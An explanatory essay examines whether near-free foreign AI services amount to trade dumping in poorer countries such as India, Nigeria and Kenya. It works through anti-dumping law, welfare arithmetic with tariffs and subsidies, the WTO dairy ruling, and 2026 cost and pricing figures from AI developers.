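# Dumping of near-zero-cost AI services on economies that cannot compete

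## The question and the trade concepts it needs

An AI service is work that an AI model does for users over the internet, free or for a fee, through a chatbot, an agent that carries out whole tasks, or an interface for programmers. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, run the most capable models, and they offer many of their services in poorer countries free or for a few dollars a month. Some writers fear that local service businesses cannot survive such prices. They call the practice dumping, which in trade law means exporting a product below its normal value, usually its price in the exporter's home market. They compare it with exports of subsidised grain, which they say ruined farmers in importing countries.

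Exam coaching in India is a fair example. 99 Notes, an institute in Delhi, had around 600 students preparing for the civil service examination in 2025. It has since closed, and its founder, Anmol Goyal, calls AI "a key factor" in ThePrint's *UPSC aspirants are replacing coaching institutes with ChatGPT* (2026). Shubham Guliya, a 23-year-old candidate who tried two other centres, now prepares with ChatGPT alone. Coaching costs hundreds of thousands of rupees, and Guliya finds that the free version of the chatbot does everything he needs. Lower fees at large institutes also contributed to the closures, as did stricter government rules introduced after a student drowned in a coaching centre's basement library.

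AI companies have pushed hard into this market with free products. Google's assistant Gemini generates free mock papers for the engineering entrance examination, according to The Morning Context's *With Gemini in test prep, India's education businesses have little time*. In October 2025 OpenAI announced a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan, for users in India, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) reported. Google and the AI search company Perplexity made similar offers through phone companies. Perplexity's offer went to all of the operator Airtel's roughly 360 million customers, according to BestMediaInfo's *Why Perplexity, Gemini and ChatGPT are free in India* (2025). The first free years of ChatGPT Go ended in November 2026, and the plan now renews at 399 rupees a month, less than $5, unless the user cancels, according to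 Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). In *The Hidden Cost of Free AI*, CyberPeace fears that such pricing will push India's own AI startups aside and leave a few foreign companies in control.

The question is whether cheap foreign AI services leave a poorer country worse off and, if so, whether its government can respond in a way that costs less than the harm.

### Why economists usually welcome a cheap import

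Most trade economists presume that a cheap import makes a country richer. Their main reason is comparative advantage, the principle that a country gains by specialising in whatever it gives up least to produce, even if foreigners produce everything more efficiently.

Suppose a worker in a rich country can do 12 sets of accounts or pack 6 crates of fruit in a week, and a worker in a poor country can do 2 sets or pack 4 crates. The rich country is better at both, but it gives up 2 sets of accounts for each crate it packs, while the poor country gives up only half a set. If they trade one crate for one set, the poor country can move one worker from accounts to fruit for a week, losing 2 sets and gaining 4 crates. It then swaps 3 of the crates for 3 sets and ends the week one set and one crate ahead. The rich country uses a quarter of a worker's week to do those 3 sets, so it gives up 1.5 crates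 and receives 3.

If an AI model then lets each worker in the rich country do 120 sets of accounts a week, the rich country gives up 20 sets for every crate of fruit it grows. The poor country may now get far more accounts for each crate than before, so its comparative advantage in fruit has grown. Comparative advantage depends on ratios, so no country can lose it in everything at once.

The arithmetic makes two assumptions. The first is that the bookkeeper can become a fruit packer and that somebody wants the extra fruit. The second is that the poor country's output of 2 sets a week is fixed, though its bookkeepers might have reached 10 with a few years' practice. Most of the serious arguments about AI dumping are against one of these assumptions.

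### Surplus, tariffs and subsidies

Economists use two measures to work out how much a country gains or loses. Consumer surplus is the gap between the most buyers would have paid and what they do pay. Producer surplus is the gap between what sellers receive and the least they would have accepted.

An invented country has 1,000 small firms that might pay for monthly bookkeeping. None would pay more than $100 a month, and ten more firms buy for every dollar the price falls below that. The cheapest local bookkeeper will work for $20 a client, and every dollar above that attracts enough bookkeepers to serve ten more firms. Supply and demand meet at $60, where 400 firms buy. Consumer surplus is the area of a triangle, half of 400 times $40, or $8,000 a month, and producer surplus is the same.

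A foreign AI service arrives that does the same job for $20. Now 800 firms buy bookkeeping, all of them from abroad. The local industry disappears, and bookkeepers lose $8,000 a month of producer surplus, the amount they earned above the minimum they would have accepted for the work. Consumer surplus rises by $24,000 a month.

The government has two obvious ways to bring some bookkeepers back. It can put a $10 tariff (a tax on imports) on each AI package, or it can pay local bookkeepers a $10 subsidy for each client. The monthly results for all four cases follow.

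| | Buyers pay | Clients served locally | Consumer surplus | Producer surplus | Public budget | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI service | $60 | 400 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $0 | $16,000 |
| AI service at $20 | $20 | 0 | $32,000 | $0 | $0 | $32,000 |
| AI service with $10 tariff | $30 | 100 | $24,500 | $500 | +$6,000 | $31,000 |
| AI service with $10 local subsidy | $20 | 100 | $32,000 | $500 | −$1,000 | $31,500 |

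Both measures restore work for 100 clients. The tariff costs the country $1,000 a month and the subsidy $500. The tariff costs more because it also drives away 100 firms that would have bought at $20. But the tariff raises government revenue, while the subsidy uses it, which may matter more to a government that struggles to collect taxes.

The figures in the table are the same whether the AI service costs $20 because the supplier is very efficient, because its investors are covering a loss, or because its own government is paying half the bill. In the last two cases, foreigners are subsidizing the country's small firms. This is the main reason many economists have little sympathy for complaints about dumping as such.

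Two recent models try to add what the table leaves out. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) treats AI as an input that a country buys from a foreign supplier. In the textbook version, where the country can sell everything it makes at world prices, cheaper AI always raises national income. In the main version, both sectors sell only at home. Workers displaced by AI crowd into the other sector and push down wages there, while the supplier, a monopolist, charges as much as firms will pay. The country's welfare can then fall because the fees go abroad. This concern applies to expensive AI, though, since a truly free chatbot generates no fees to send abroad.

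Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, starts with an accounting firm that hands its work to a foreign AI agent. The firm's clients are still local, but part of what they pay now leaves the country, and the country has to earn that money by exporting. If trade must balance and exporters use no agents themselves, his formula reduces to

income = output of tradable goods ÷ (s + n × m)

where s is the share of household spending that goes on tradable goods, n the share that goes on local services open to agents, and m the fraction of those services' revenue that firms pay to foreign AI suppliers. His figures for Brazil are 0.364 for s and 0.354 for n. If m goes from zero to a tenth, the bottom line rises from 0.364 to about 0.399, and income falls by about 9 per cent unless tradable output grows by nearly 10 per cent.

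That large loss from a modest change depends on the strong assumption that wages have already fallen to the lowest level people will work for, so displaced workers go without paid hours. With full employment, and before any change in foreign prices, Levy Yeyati finds that cost-saving adoption raises the volume of production. Even in the bad case, consumption can rise while income falls if agents become cheap enough. He has no data on how many tasks agents have taken over or how suppliers split the savings with buyers, so he tries a range of values for both. The model is best read as an account of when the table's optimistic total would be wrong.

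### How a service crosses a border

Tariffs were designed for goods that pass through a port, which AI services do not. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) classifies trade by how the service reaches the buyer. The buyer may travel, the company may open a branch, or a worker may go abroad. In mode 1, cross-border supply, only the service moves, as when a shop in Accra uses a model in a Virginia data centre to do its accounts. From 1998, WTO members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. According to Mmegi's *The new era of data colonialism* (2026), that promise lapsed on 31 March 2026 after members failed to agree on an extension.

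Advertising in Lagos gives an idea of how little of such an import a government can see. Nigerian banks and consumer brands now make many of their adverts in-house with tools such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, according to BusinessDay's *How AI rewired Nigeria's advertising industry*. James Akintola, who owns a post-production studio, used to get six or seven jobs a month and now gets two in most months. The AI company never bid against Akintola. It sold a subscription to the studio's customers, who then did the work themselves. (The 2023 devaluation of the naira has also hurt, since it pushed up the cost of conventional shoots by as much as 300 per cent.)

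Nigeria's advertising regulator in effect taxes AI-generated adverts. It classes them as foreign content and charges 1.5 million naira to vet each one, compared with roughly 100,000 for a more traditional local advert. An AI-assisted commercial costs between 300,000 and 2.5 million naira to make, so the fee can exceed the cost of production. BusinessDay suggests that the fee may have slowed the spread of AI adverts on the main broadcast networks, though they are widespread online.

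### Two channels, and why only one looks like dumping

In Delhi and Lagos, a foreign AI service competes with local providers in their home market. This home-market channel has the ingredients of a dumping complaint: a foreign seller, a low price, a local industry that loses customers, and an import on which the government could in principle put a duty.

Nairobi is a different case, in which customers in richer countries use AI in place of workers abroad. One can call this the outsourcing channel. The Next Web's *Kenya bet its graduates on gig work in 2022* reports that early this decade at least 40,000 people in Nairobi earned money by writing essays for cheating students overseas, a trade that has since shrunk to almost nothing. Frida Mwangi, who transcribed interviews and medical files for clients online, began losing work in 2017, well before ChatGPT, and eventually lost all of it. In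 2022 the government adopted a ten-year plan that relied on this kind of outsourcing.

Kenyan essay writers lost customers abroad when people such as a student in Leeds switched to an American chatbot. Kenya cannot put a duty on that switch, because no cheap product entered the country. The closest parallel is probably Indian indigo, which lost its European buyers to synthetic dye around 1900. A Kenyan tariff on chatbots might even hurt the remaining writers, since one who says business is as good as ever drafts with AI and rewrites by hand.

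The outsourcing channel still matters, and in one respect it is the harsher of the two. If AI puts a Delhi institute out of business, Indian students have at least saved their fees. But when a Nairobi transcriber loses a foreign client to AI, the saving goes to the client's country, so Kenya has no consumer surplus to offset the loss. Kenya also needs export earnings to pay for imports, including AI services. In Levy Yeyati's model, when export prices fall, a country must sell more abroad to keep the same income. Workers who lose foreign clients will also look for local ones, in a market where AI may already be cutting prices.

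*The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) points out that AI can affect even a country where few people use it, through trade, outsourcing and the money that migrants send home. Cheng (2025), in *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies*, argues that automation could remove the early rungs of the development ladder, the sequence of export industries by which poor countries have grown rich. But evidence of lost outsourcing work is not evidence of dumping, and the two problems need different remedies.

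### The argument in six premises

Spelled out, the case that AI dumping harms poorer countries and that they should act against it needs something like the following.

1. Suppliers sell AI services below cost or with state support. A free year of a paid plan looks like an obvious case, though the cost of serving one more user may be small. This premise matters for trade law, and also because a price that depends on investors' patience may not last.
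2. AI services replace what local firms and workers sell. They could also make local firms better at their jobs. A civil service coach told ThePrint that students use AI for mock tests and marking, and that it has not yet replaced a teacher.
3. The losses outweigh the buyers' gains. The bookkeeping table counts against this one. Levy Yeyati's wage floor, and the fees that Athey and Scott Morton see leaving the country, count for it.
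4. The lost industry would have become competitive. The economists Sundaram and Wesselbaum, in the University of Auckland's *Economists urge action to prevent ‘AI poverty traps’* (2025), worry that reliance on foreign AI could stifle local innovation. In the invented country, the claim would be that bookkeepers were on their way to doing the job for less than $20.
5. The country later pays through higher prices or lost access. Levy Yeyati describes one way this could happen. As fewer people do the work, the skill fades, going back to human labour gets more expensive, and the supplier can charge more when contracts come up for renewal. No single firm has a reason to prevent this, since its own choice barely affects the national stock of skill. A rival supplier to whom buyers could easily switch would cap the price. Danish (2026), in *AI and the Global South*, has a broader fear, that poorer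 countries will settle into supplying data and cheap labour while the returns from AI go elsewhere.
6. The available countermeasures cost less than the harm. The $10 tariff in the table costs the country $1,000 a month and gives bookkeepers $500, so it needs some further benefit to justify it.

The complaint depends on some of these premises more than others. If AI services replace little of what local people sell, the complaint mostly fails. Premises 4 and 5 are reasons to expect premise 3 to come true over time, and either might be enough without the other. Premise 1 makes this a complaint about dumping, but a government could drop that premise and still argue for protection. An import that is cheap because the supplier is good at making it can also prevent a local industry from developing.

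## What counts as dumping

People use the word dumping for at least four practices: selling abroad for less than at home, selling abroad for less than the product costs to make, exporting with a subsidy, and simply selling very cheaply. *Response to unfair trade practices*, a guide to the trade rules, notes that in everyday speech, people tend to call all low-cost imports dumping. Trade law defines the term more narrowly, mainly in Article VI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty on trade in goods that is now part of WTO law. GATT does not cover services (Vermulst 2002, *Training Module on Anti-Dumping*), so an AI service could meet the definition and still escape an anti-dumping duty. Even so, Article VI gives the most exact account of what a complaint of dumping means.

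### Home price, cost and the margin

Under Article VI, which the WTO's *Article VI Anti-Dumping and Countervailing Duties* prints in full, the normal value of an export is ordinarily the price buyers in the exporting country pay for the same or a closely similar product. If there is no usable home price, investigators use the price in another export market or calculate a value from the cost of production plus a reasonable addition for selling costs and profit.

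Trade law therefore uses cost as a fallback. The WTO's 1994 *Agreement on Implementation of Article VI* lets investigators set aside the home price only in certain situations, such as when home sales are tiny compared with sales to the importing country. They may also disregard home sales made at a loss. The losses must normally have lasted a year, affect a substantial share of sales (a fifth is enough) and leave the producer unable to recover its costs within a reasonable time. An AI company that loses money on its customers at home may therefore not be able to use its low home price as a defence.

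The size of the dumping is the margin:

dumping margin = (normal value − export price) ÷ export price × 100

Vermulst gives the example of a product that sells for 100 at home and 80 abroad, which has a dumping margin of 20 ÷ 80, or 25 per cent. An importing country may not charge an anti-dumping duty above the margin, and it must drop the case if the margin is below 2 per cent.

The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), an American group that has tracked underpriced US grain exports since the 1990s, uses a different formula:

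IATP's dumping rate = (full cost − export price) ÷ full cost × 100

A crop that costs 100 and sells for 80 has an IATP rate of 20 per cent. The gap between the two formulas' results widens as the export price falls. IATP's rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, while the trade-law margin has no upper limit. *The true costs of US agricultural dumping* (Murphy and Hansen-Kuhn, 2019) puts the rate for American wheat in 2017 at 38 per cent, and the same cost and price would give about 61 per cent in the trade-law formula. IATP's cost figure also includes government support for the crop, transport to the port and, in place of a profit, what farmers' land and labour could have earned elsewhere. An AI company's margin can be compared with IATP's figures only after one of them is converted.

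### Subsidised exports

Subsidies are a separate complaint from dumping and have their own remedy. The WTO's subsidies agreement, as reproduced in the US Trade Compliance Center's *Multilateral Agreements On Trade In Goods*, defines a subsidy as a financial contribution by a government or public body, such as a grant, loan or injection of capital. The contribution must also confer a benefit, according to the outline of the rules in *Article XVI*. An importing country may respond with a countervailing duty no larger than the subsidy.

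A subsidised exporter is not necessarily dumping. If a government pays half of a company's costs and the company cuts its price equally at home and abroad, there is no gap between the two prices. A company can also dump without public money. Many AI companies rely on investors to cover their losses, and private investors are not a government, though a state-owned fund might count as a public body.

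### What the dairy ruling decided

Wise (2023) explains in *U.S. Agricultural Dumping* that IATP prefers a cost test because farm policy and concentrated markets distort American crop prices, which makes the home price a poor guide. For support, Wise cites a WTO ruling on Canadian milk and calls the dispute an anti-dumping case. The dispute was actually about export subsidies and centred on the WTO's Agreement on Agriculture (Janow and Staiger, *Canada*). The ruling's reasoning about cost is still useful.

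Canada kept its domestic milk price high by fixing it and limiting how much each farmer could sell at home. After losing a first case in 1999, it let farmers produce extra milk for export at whatever price they could agree with dairy processors. New Zealand and the United States argued that the cheap milk was still a subsidy to processors who exported cheese and other products. The judges needed a way to measure what the milk was worth to the farmers who sold it.

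In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, needed a benchmark for the price of Canadian export milk. It rejected the domestic price because the government had set it to favour farmers, so a farmer who accepted less was not necessarily giving anything away. It also rejected the world price, since subsidies might be the reason Canadian milk could match it. Instead it chose average total cost, meaning the fixed and variable costs of all the milk, for home and export, divided by the quantity. The judges accepted that a farmer may sensibly sell extra milk for anything above its marginal cost, but if export sales do not cover a share of the cost of the cattle and milking sheds, the money must come from elsewhere, such as highly profitable sales in another market.

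Much in the dispute depended on how costs were counted. Export milk sold for between C$19 and C$37 a hectolitre, and New Zealand put the average cost at almost C$57. Canada replied that such estimates included wages that farming families never paid themselves. The cheapest producer's costs were around C$30 in an American chart and around C$19 in a Canadian one. The judges could not settle the matter in 2001. In a second report, in December 2002, the WTO's Appellate Body held that unpaid family labour and the owners' own capital count as costs, and that costs should be averaged across the whole industry. Canada lost because farmers were selling below that average and the government's control of the home market financed the difference, according to the summary in the WTO's *Canada* (2021).

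The ruling gives less support to a general cost test than Wise implies. The judges adopted average total cost for a case in which a government had fixed the home price, and they held that a sale below cost is an export subsidy only if government action finances the loss. AI companies mostly set their own home prices, so an investigator would normally start with those. The argument about fixed costs also applies to AI. A subscriber in Lagos who pays more than the cost of answering their questions adds to the company's income, but other customers or investors may be paying for most of the research and training.

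### A bookkeeping service at $2

A second invented country is larger than the one with 1,000 small firms. Its local bookkeepers charge 100,000 clients $10 a month each, for a total of $1 million a month. A foreign AI service offers the same work for $2 a month, though it charges $5 at home. Its average total cost is $4 per client, and its marginal cost is $1, mostly for inference (running the model to answer requests).

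| Yardstick | Value | Gap to the $2 price | Margin, trade-law formula | Rate, IATP formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home price | $5 | $3 | 150% | not used |
| Average total cost | $4 | $2 | 100% | 50% |
| Marginal cost | $1 | none | nil | nil |

A trade lawyer would report a margin of 150 per cent, because the supplier has a home price that covers its costs. The 100 per cent figure would matter only if the home price were unusable, and it would then be somewhat higher, since a constructed value includes a profit. With a profit of 10 per cent on cost, normal value is $4.40 and the margin is 120 per cent. Marginal cost is not a normal value in trade law, but it is the relevant cost for the supplier's decision, because each extra client at $2 brings in $1 more than it costs to serve.

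The $4 average total cost depends on how the company writes off its fixed costs. It consists of $1 of marginal cost and $3 of fixed cost. If the $3 is a training bill written off over one year, spreading it over three years with the same number of clients would cut the fixed cost to $1 and average total cost to $2, which would eliminate the dumping margin. Under the 1994 agreement, investigators normally start from the company's own records, including the write-off periods it has used in the past, and adjust for one-off costs that benefit later production. A training run is arguably such a cost, so a real case would depend heavily on how long a model stays useful.

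### Dumped or merely cheap

If the supplier instead charges $5 in both countries, there is no dumping, but the AI service still costs half as much as a local bookkeeper. If it charged $4 in both countries, it would cover its average total cost and undercut the bookkeepers by more. The largest anti-dumping duty the law would allow on the $2 service is $3, which would raise its price to $5. If clients think the AI service and the bookkeepers are equally good, the bookkeepers lose them at either price.

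An anti-dumping complaint is weaker if the AI service would take customers from local firms even at an undumped price. Investigators must find that the dumping is causing or threatening material injury to a domestic industry, or materially holding back the creation of one. They may not blame the dumping for harm from other sources. The 1994 agreement's examples of such sources include imports at undumped prices, changing patterns of consumption and developments in technology. Suppose an AI bookkeeping service would charge $5 without dumping but charges $2. The dumping harms a local bookkeeper only through the loss of clients who would have stayed if the price were $5, because the others would have left for the new technology anyway.

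The injured firms must also make a "like product", one that is identical to the import or closely resembles it. Vermulst calls this definition strict. A set of monthly accounts may be much the same whether a person or a model prepared it. A chatbot and a year in a Delhi coaching institute are harder to call alike, even when students use one in place of the other.

### Free, discounted and donated AI

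Real AI services rarely have prices as simple as $2 and $5. A chatbot may be free in every country, for example, and it then passes the home-price test because its home and export prices are equal. An investigator might instead set aside the home price as loss-making and construct a value from cost, if giving something away counts as a sale at all. The gap would then be the full cost of serving a user. The percentage margin would be undefined, because the formula divides by an export price of zero. IATP's formula gives 100 per cent for any free product, however little it costs to provide.

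OpenAI's free year of ChatGPT Go in India is closer to the textbook case, if customers in the United States were paying for the same plan at the time. But the company could describe the free year as an opening discount on a longer subscription, since users who keep the plan must pay after that. The 1994 agreement requires investigators to allow for differences in the terms of sale.

A subscription sold for less in poorer countries than at home is dumped under the home-price test, as the bookkeeping service shows. The supplier's best defence is probably that the products differ. If the cheaper plan runs a smaller model or allows fewer requests, investigators must take this into account. They may not have to allow for the buyers' lower incomes. The agreement's list of relevant differences is open-ended, but an allowance for income would excuse much of the price discrimination that the definition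 is meant to catch.

A company that donates an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, charges the same price, zero, in every country. Its cost per user depends on how many people take a copy, which the company may not know. A local firm that runs the model on its own computers to sell bookkeeping is using it as an input and is a domestic producer, however low its fees. In 1960, a group of GATT experts considered importers who resell foreign goods at a loss to gain a foothold. The group concluded that this was not dumping so long as the exporter's own price was not below normal value, but that it could become dumping if the exporter reimbursed the importer's loss. By analogy, a foreign AI company that paid local firms to give its service away might be dumping, while one that only published a model for everyone probably would not be.

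Advertising raises a different difficulty because someone other than the user pays. Investigators may construct an export price when a "compensatory arrangement" with a third party makes the actual price unreliable. If they treated advertising as such an arrangement and counted advertising revenue as the price, a service that earned $3 a month per user at home and 50 cents in a poorer country would have a dumping margin of 500 per cent. Yet users would pay nothing in either country, and the whole difference would come from what advertisers will spend to reach them.

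### Why ordinary firms dump

A supplier can have a large dumping margin without intending to harm its rivals. *A 'Reciprocal Dumping' Model of International Trade* (Brander and Krugman, 1983) showed that competition between profit-seeking firms can be enough to cause dumping. In its basic model, two identical countries each have one firm making the same product, and shipping it abroad is costly. Each firm decides separately how much to sell in each country, taking the other firm's sales as given. A firm with a large share of a market holds back, because selling more lowers the price on everything it already sells there. A firm with a small share loses less from that price drop, so it accepts a smaller markup. As a result, each firm sells in the other's market and absorbs some or all of the shipping cost.

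The formulas in Brander and Krugman's 1980 version make this easy to try out. Let c be the cost of making a unit, g the fraction of a shipment that survives the journey (a stand-in for transport costs), and e the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. Then in each country

price = c × e × (1 + g) ÷ (g × (2e − 1))

Say a unit costs $1 to make, four-fifths of each shipment arrives and e is 2. Without trade, each firm has a monopoly at home and charges $2. With trade, the price is $1.50 in both countries, and the foreign firm has a third of each market. An exporter earns $1.50 on each unit that arrives, which works out to $1.20 on each unit it ships. It earns $1.50 on each unit it sells at home, so its dumping margin is 25 per cent. Both firms are dumping, though neither has a subsidy or is trying to destroy the other, and both sell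 every unit for more than it costs. Buyers pay a quarter less than they did without trade.

Reciprocal dumping lowers prices but wastes resources on shipping identical goods in both directions, so its overall effect on welfare is mixed. Brander and Krugman found it clearly beneficial when new firms can enter freely. *Reciprocal Dumping with Product Differentiation* (Friberg and Ganslandt, 2008) found that it can make total surplus lower than it would be without trade, even when the firms' products differ.

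AI services cost almost nothing to ship. When transport is free (g equal to 1), the gap between home and export price in the model vanishes, so shipping is unlikely to explain much AI dumping. Brander and Krugman also recall an older explanation that fits better. A firm that can keep two markets separate charges less where buyers are more sensitive to price. A monopolist's most profitable price is its marginal cost times e ÷ (e − 1), where e is the price elasticity of demand. For the bookkeeping service, whose marginal cost is $1, that price is $5 where e is 1.25 and $2 where e is 2. The 150 per cent margin could arise simply because buyers in the poorer country are more sensitive to price.

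A dumping margin is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing, and trade law does not treat it as proof of bad intent. Vermulst lists several motives for dumping, from getting rid of surplus output in a slump to driving out competitors, and none of them affects whether a sale meets the definition. Article VI condemns dumping only when it injures an industry or holds one back, and does not forbid companies from dumping. The WTO's *Anti-dumping* page takes no position on whether dumping is unfair competition. A government that accuses an AI supplier of predatory pricing needs other evidence, for example that the supplier could plausibly raise prices once its rivals have gone.

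Dumping can still do harm when the motive is innocent. In Brander and Krugman's model, each country has a firm that exports to the other, and neither firm improves with practice. A poorer country with no AI exporter gets the low prices but loses local sales, and has no export profits to offset the loss.

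## Whether AI services are sold below cost

Whether an AI service is sold below cost depends on which of the developer's costs its price has to cover. Before release, the developer pays researchers to design the model and rents or buys thousands of chips to train it. After release, it pays for more chips to run the model for users, as well as for sales staff, support and free accounts.

Ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer, but every answer from an AI model takes more computing. Singh (2026), in *AI companies must watch out for freeloaders burning tokens for free*, links more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies to people who abuse multiple accounts, for instance to repeat free trials, which use computing that no customer pays for. Singh works for Stripe, a payments company that sells protection against this abuse.

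The cost of one more answer depends on whether chips are idle. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *The finances of AI* that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, including power. If the owner writes off the $38 billion over five years, running costs are only about a tenth of the yearly total. When there is spare capacity, an extra answer therefore costs little more than the electricity. When the data centre is full, the supplier has to rent more chips or make another customer wait. A student in Patna who asks questions in the morning, while American offices are closed, may be much cheaper to serve than the average user.

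AI developers have been short of chips in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing capacity under short-term contracts, and told investors that this capacity costs significantly more than capacity under long-term contracts (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). In such a quarter, serving one more user could cost more than serving the average user.

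### One job at a published price

Developers usually charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million tokens that the customer sends and $10 per million that the model generates, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*. If a month's bookkeeping for a small shop takes 250,000 tokens of invoices and bank records as input and 50,000 tokens of output, the customer pays 50 cents for the input and 50 cents for the output, or $1 in total.

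Anthropic published its costs when it applied to list its shares. If the bookkeeping job is typical of the company's sales, the $1 charged for the job has to cover the following.

| Anthropic's costs, third quarter of 2026 | $ billion | Per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, for training as well as serving | 9.86 | 58 cents |
| Charge for a donation-matching programme | 2.00 | 12 cents |
| Everything else, including staff | 5.66 | 33 cents |
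| Total | 17.52 | $1.03 |

*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the computing bill includes the training of new models. Running the model for this job therefore costs less than 58 cents on average, at least 42 cents below the $1 price. Average total cost is $1.03, so on that test Anthropic sold at a loss. If cost were used as the normal value, the dumping margin would be 3.3 per cent, just over the 2 per cent minimum for a case.

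There is dumping only if the total includes the donation charge, which involved no cash. Without the charge, the total is 92 cents, about the same as in the second quarter.

This calculation may be wrong to treat Sonnet 5.5 as typical, because Anthropic also sells subscriptions and more expensive models, which may earn more. Competitors' prices give a partial check. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, costs $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for the earlier Claude Sonnet 5. Li Jianian, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles who runs GLM-5.2 on a local server, says it matches Claude on around 70 per cent of daily work (Liu, 2026, *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*). Either Zhipu loses money on its answers or Anthropic charges well above the cost of running a model of this kind.

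The second explanation seems more likely to me than the first, but only because other companies sell the same kind of service without having trained any models.

Fireworks, an American company, runs open-weight models for paying customers, including Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Fireworks does not develop Kimi, and it has little reason to keep selling computing for less than it pays unless its own investors are covering the loss.

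### The developers' accounts

In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic spent $1.72 on computing for every dollar of revenue. By the third quarter of 2026 the ratio had reversed, and it took in $1.72 for every dollar it spent on computing, according to Sacra. It still had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, on revenue of $17.0 billion. The quarter before, it made an operating profit of $974 million, its only one in seven quarters, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

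Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter. Most of it came about because notes that investors can convert into shares gained value along with the company, which is unrelated to what Anthropic charges customers. The cash Anthropic has used up is a better measure of how much investors have subsidized its customers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, a difference of $10 billion.

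OpenAI is much further from covering its costs than Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). That loss leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. With that pay included, OpenAI spent about $2.35 for each dollar of revenue. The comparison with Anthropic is rough, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full and OpenAI counts only its share of some of them.

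Free users account for part of OpenAI's gap. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. OpenAI began showing advertisements in February 2026, and by August they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). That is at most about a dollar a year per weekly user. A couple of jobs like the shop's accounts could cost OpenAI that much, so a free user who relies on ChatGPT for real work probably costs more to serve than advertisers pay.

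### Paying for the next model

A developer can lose money every year while each of its models makes a profit. Suppose it spends $1 billion training a model. The next year, that model earns $2 billion after running costs, and the developer spends $4 billion training a successor. It reports a $2 billion loss that year, even though the model on sale has earned twice what it cost to train. If the successor then earns $8 billion after running costs and the developer again spends $4 billion on training, it makes a $4 billion profit. Such fast growth in spending is realistic, since Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing rises about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

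One view is that investors are paying for future models while today's customers cover the cost of serving them. Anthropic's figures for 2026 fit this view fairly well, since its revenue exceeded all its computing costs, including training. Between the second and third quarters, OpenAI's revenue rose by $3.3 billion and its costs, excluding share-based pay, rose by about $4.1 billion. These totals do not settle the question because they do not separate serving from training.

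One objection to leaving training out of the cost is that a developer cannot stop training. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A company that stopped training would soon be charging for something its customers could run at home. Training then looks more like replacing worn-out machines than building a factory, and a price that never covers it is below cost in the long run. Training should probably be counted as a cost but written off over about a year. This would reduce the losses of a fast-growing developer, but OpenAI would still show a loss.

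Whether AI services are sold below cost depends partly on future sales. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months from September 2026. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup such commitments, and suggests that demand may be close to saturation. If so, customers in 2026 would have received an unintended subsidy.

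### How much of the fall in prices is progress

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and about 3-fold on a second. Such estimates are generally based on the prices users pay, so a discount financed by investors has the same effect on them as a cheaper way of running a model.

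Selling below cost can explain only part of the fall in AI prices. A supplier that goes from charging twice its cost to charging half of it cuts its price fourfold, and it cannot keep making cuts like that. If the price of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, it falls 169-fold in two years, which would leave about 42-fold for technical progress. Some of that progress is in hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, on an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Models that run on consumer graphics cards are better evidence of technical progress, because users pay for the card and the electricity themselves and the developer gives away only the training.

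The price cuts of 2026 are harder to explain by better engineering. In late May the phone maker Xiaomi cut the price of its MiMo V2.5 model by 99 per cent. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Tencent cut the price of one model by nearly 70 per cent, MiniMax halved the price of a new series, and Alibaba offered half off its newest model in a midyear sale. The analysts it cites attribute the cuts to falling costs, but also to a rush to win customers.

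American companies followed in August. OpenAI announced price cuts of 80 per cent on one model and 20 per cent on another, and Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Sonnet 5. Both Liu and AFP's *Chinese AI drives price competition among US labs* (2026) attribute the pressure on prices to cheaper Chinese models. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimated price reductions lowered its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

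At Epoch AI's rate, an 80 per cent price cut would take about seven and a half months of progress, and a 99 per cent cut nearly 22 months. Cuts to models already on sale, like these companies' cuts, should take longer, since much of the 13-fold fall probably comes from replacing a model with a smaller one that scores as well. Xiaomi was either charging many times its cost before May or charging less than cost afterwards.

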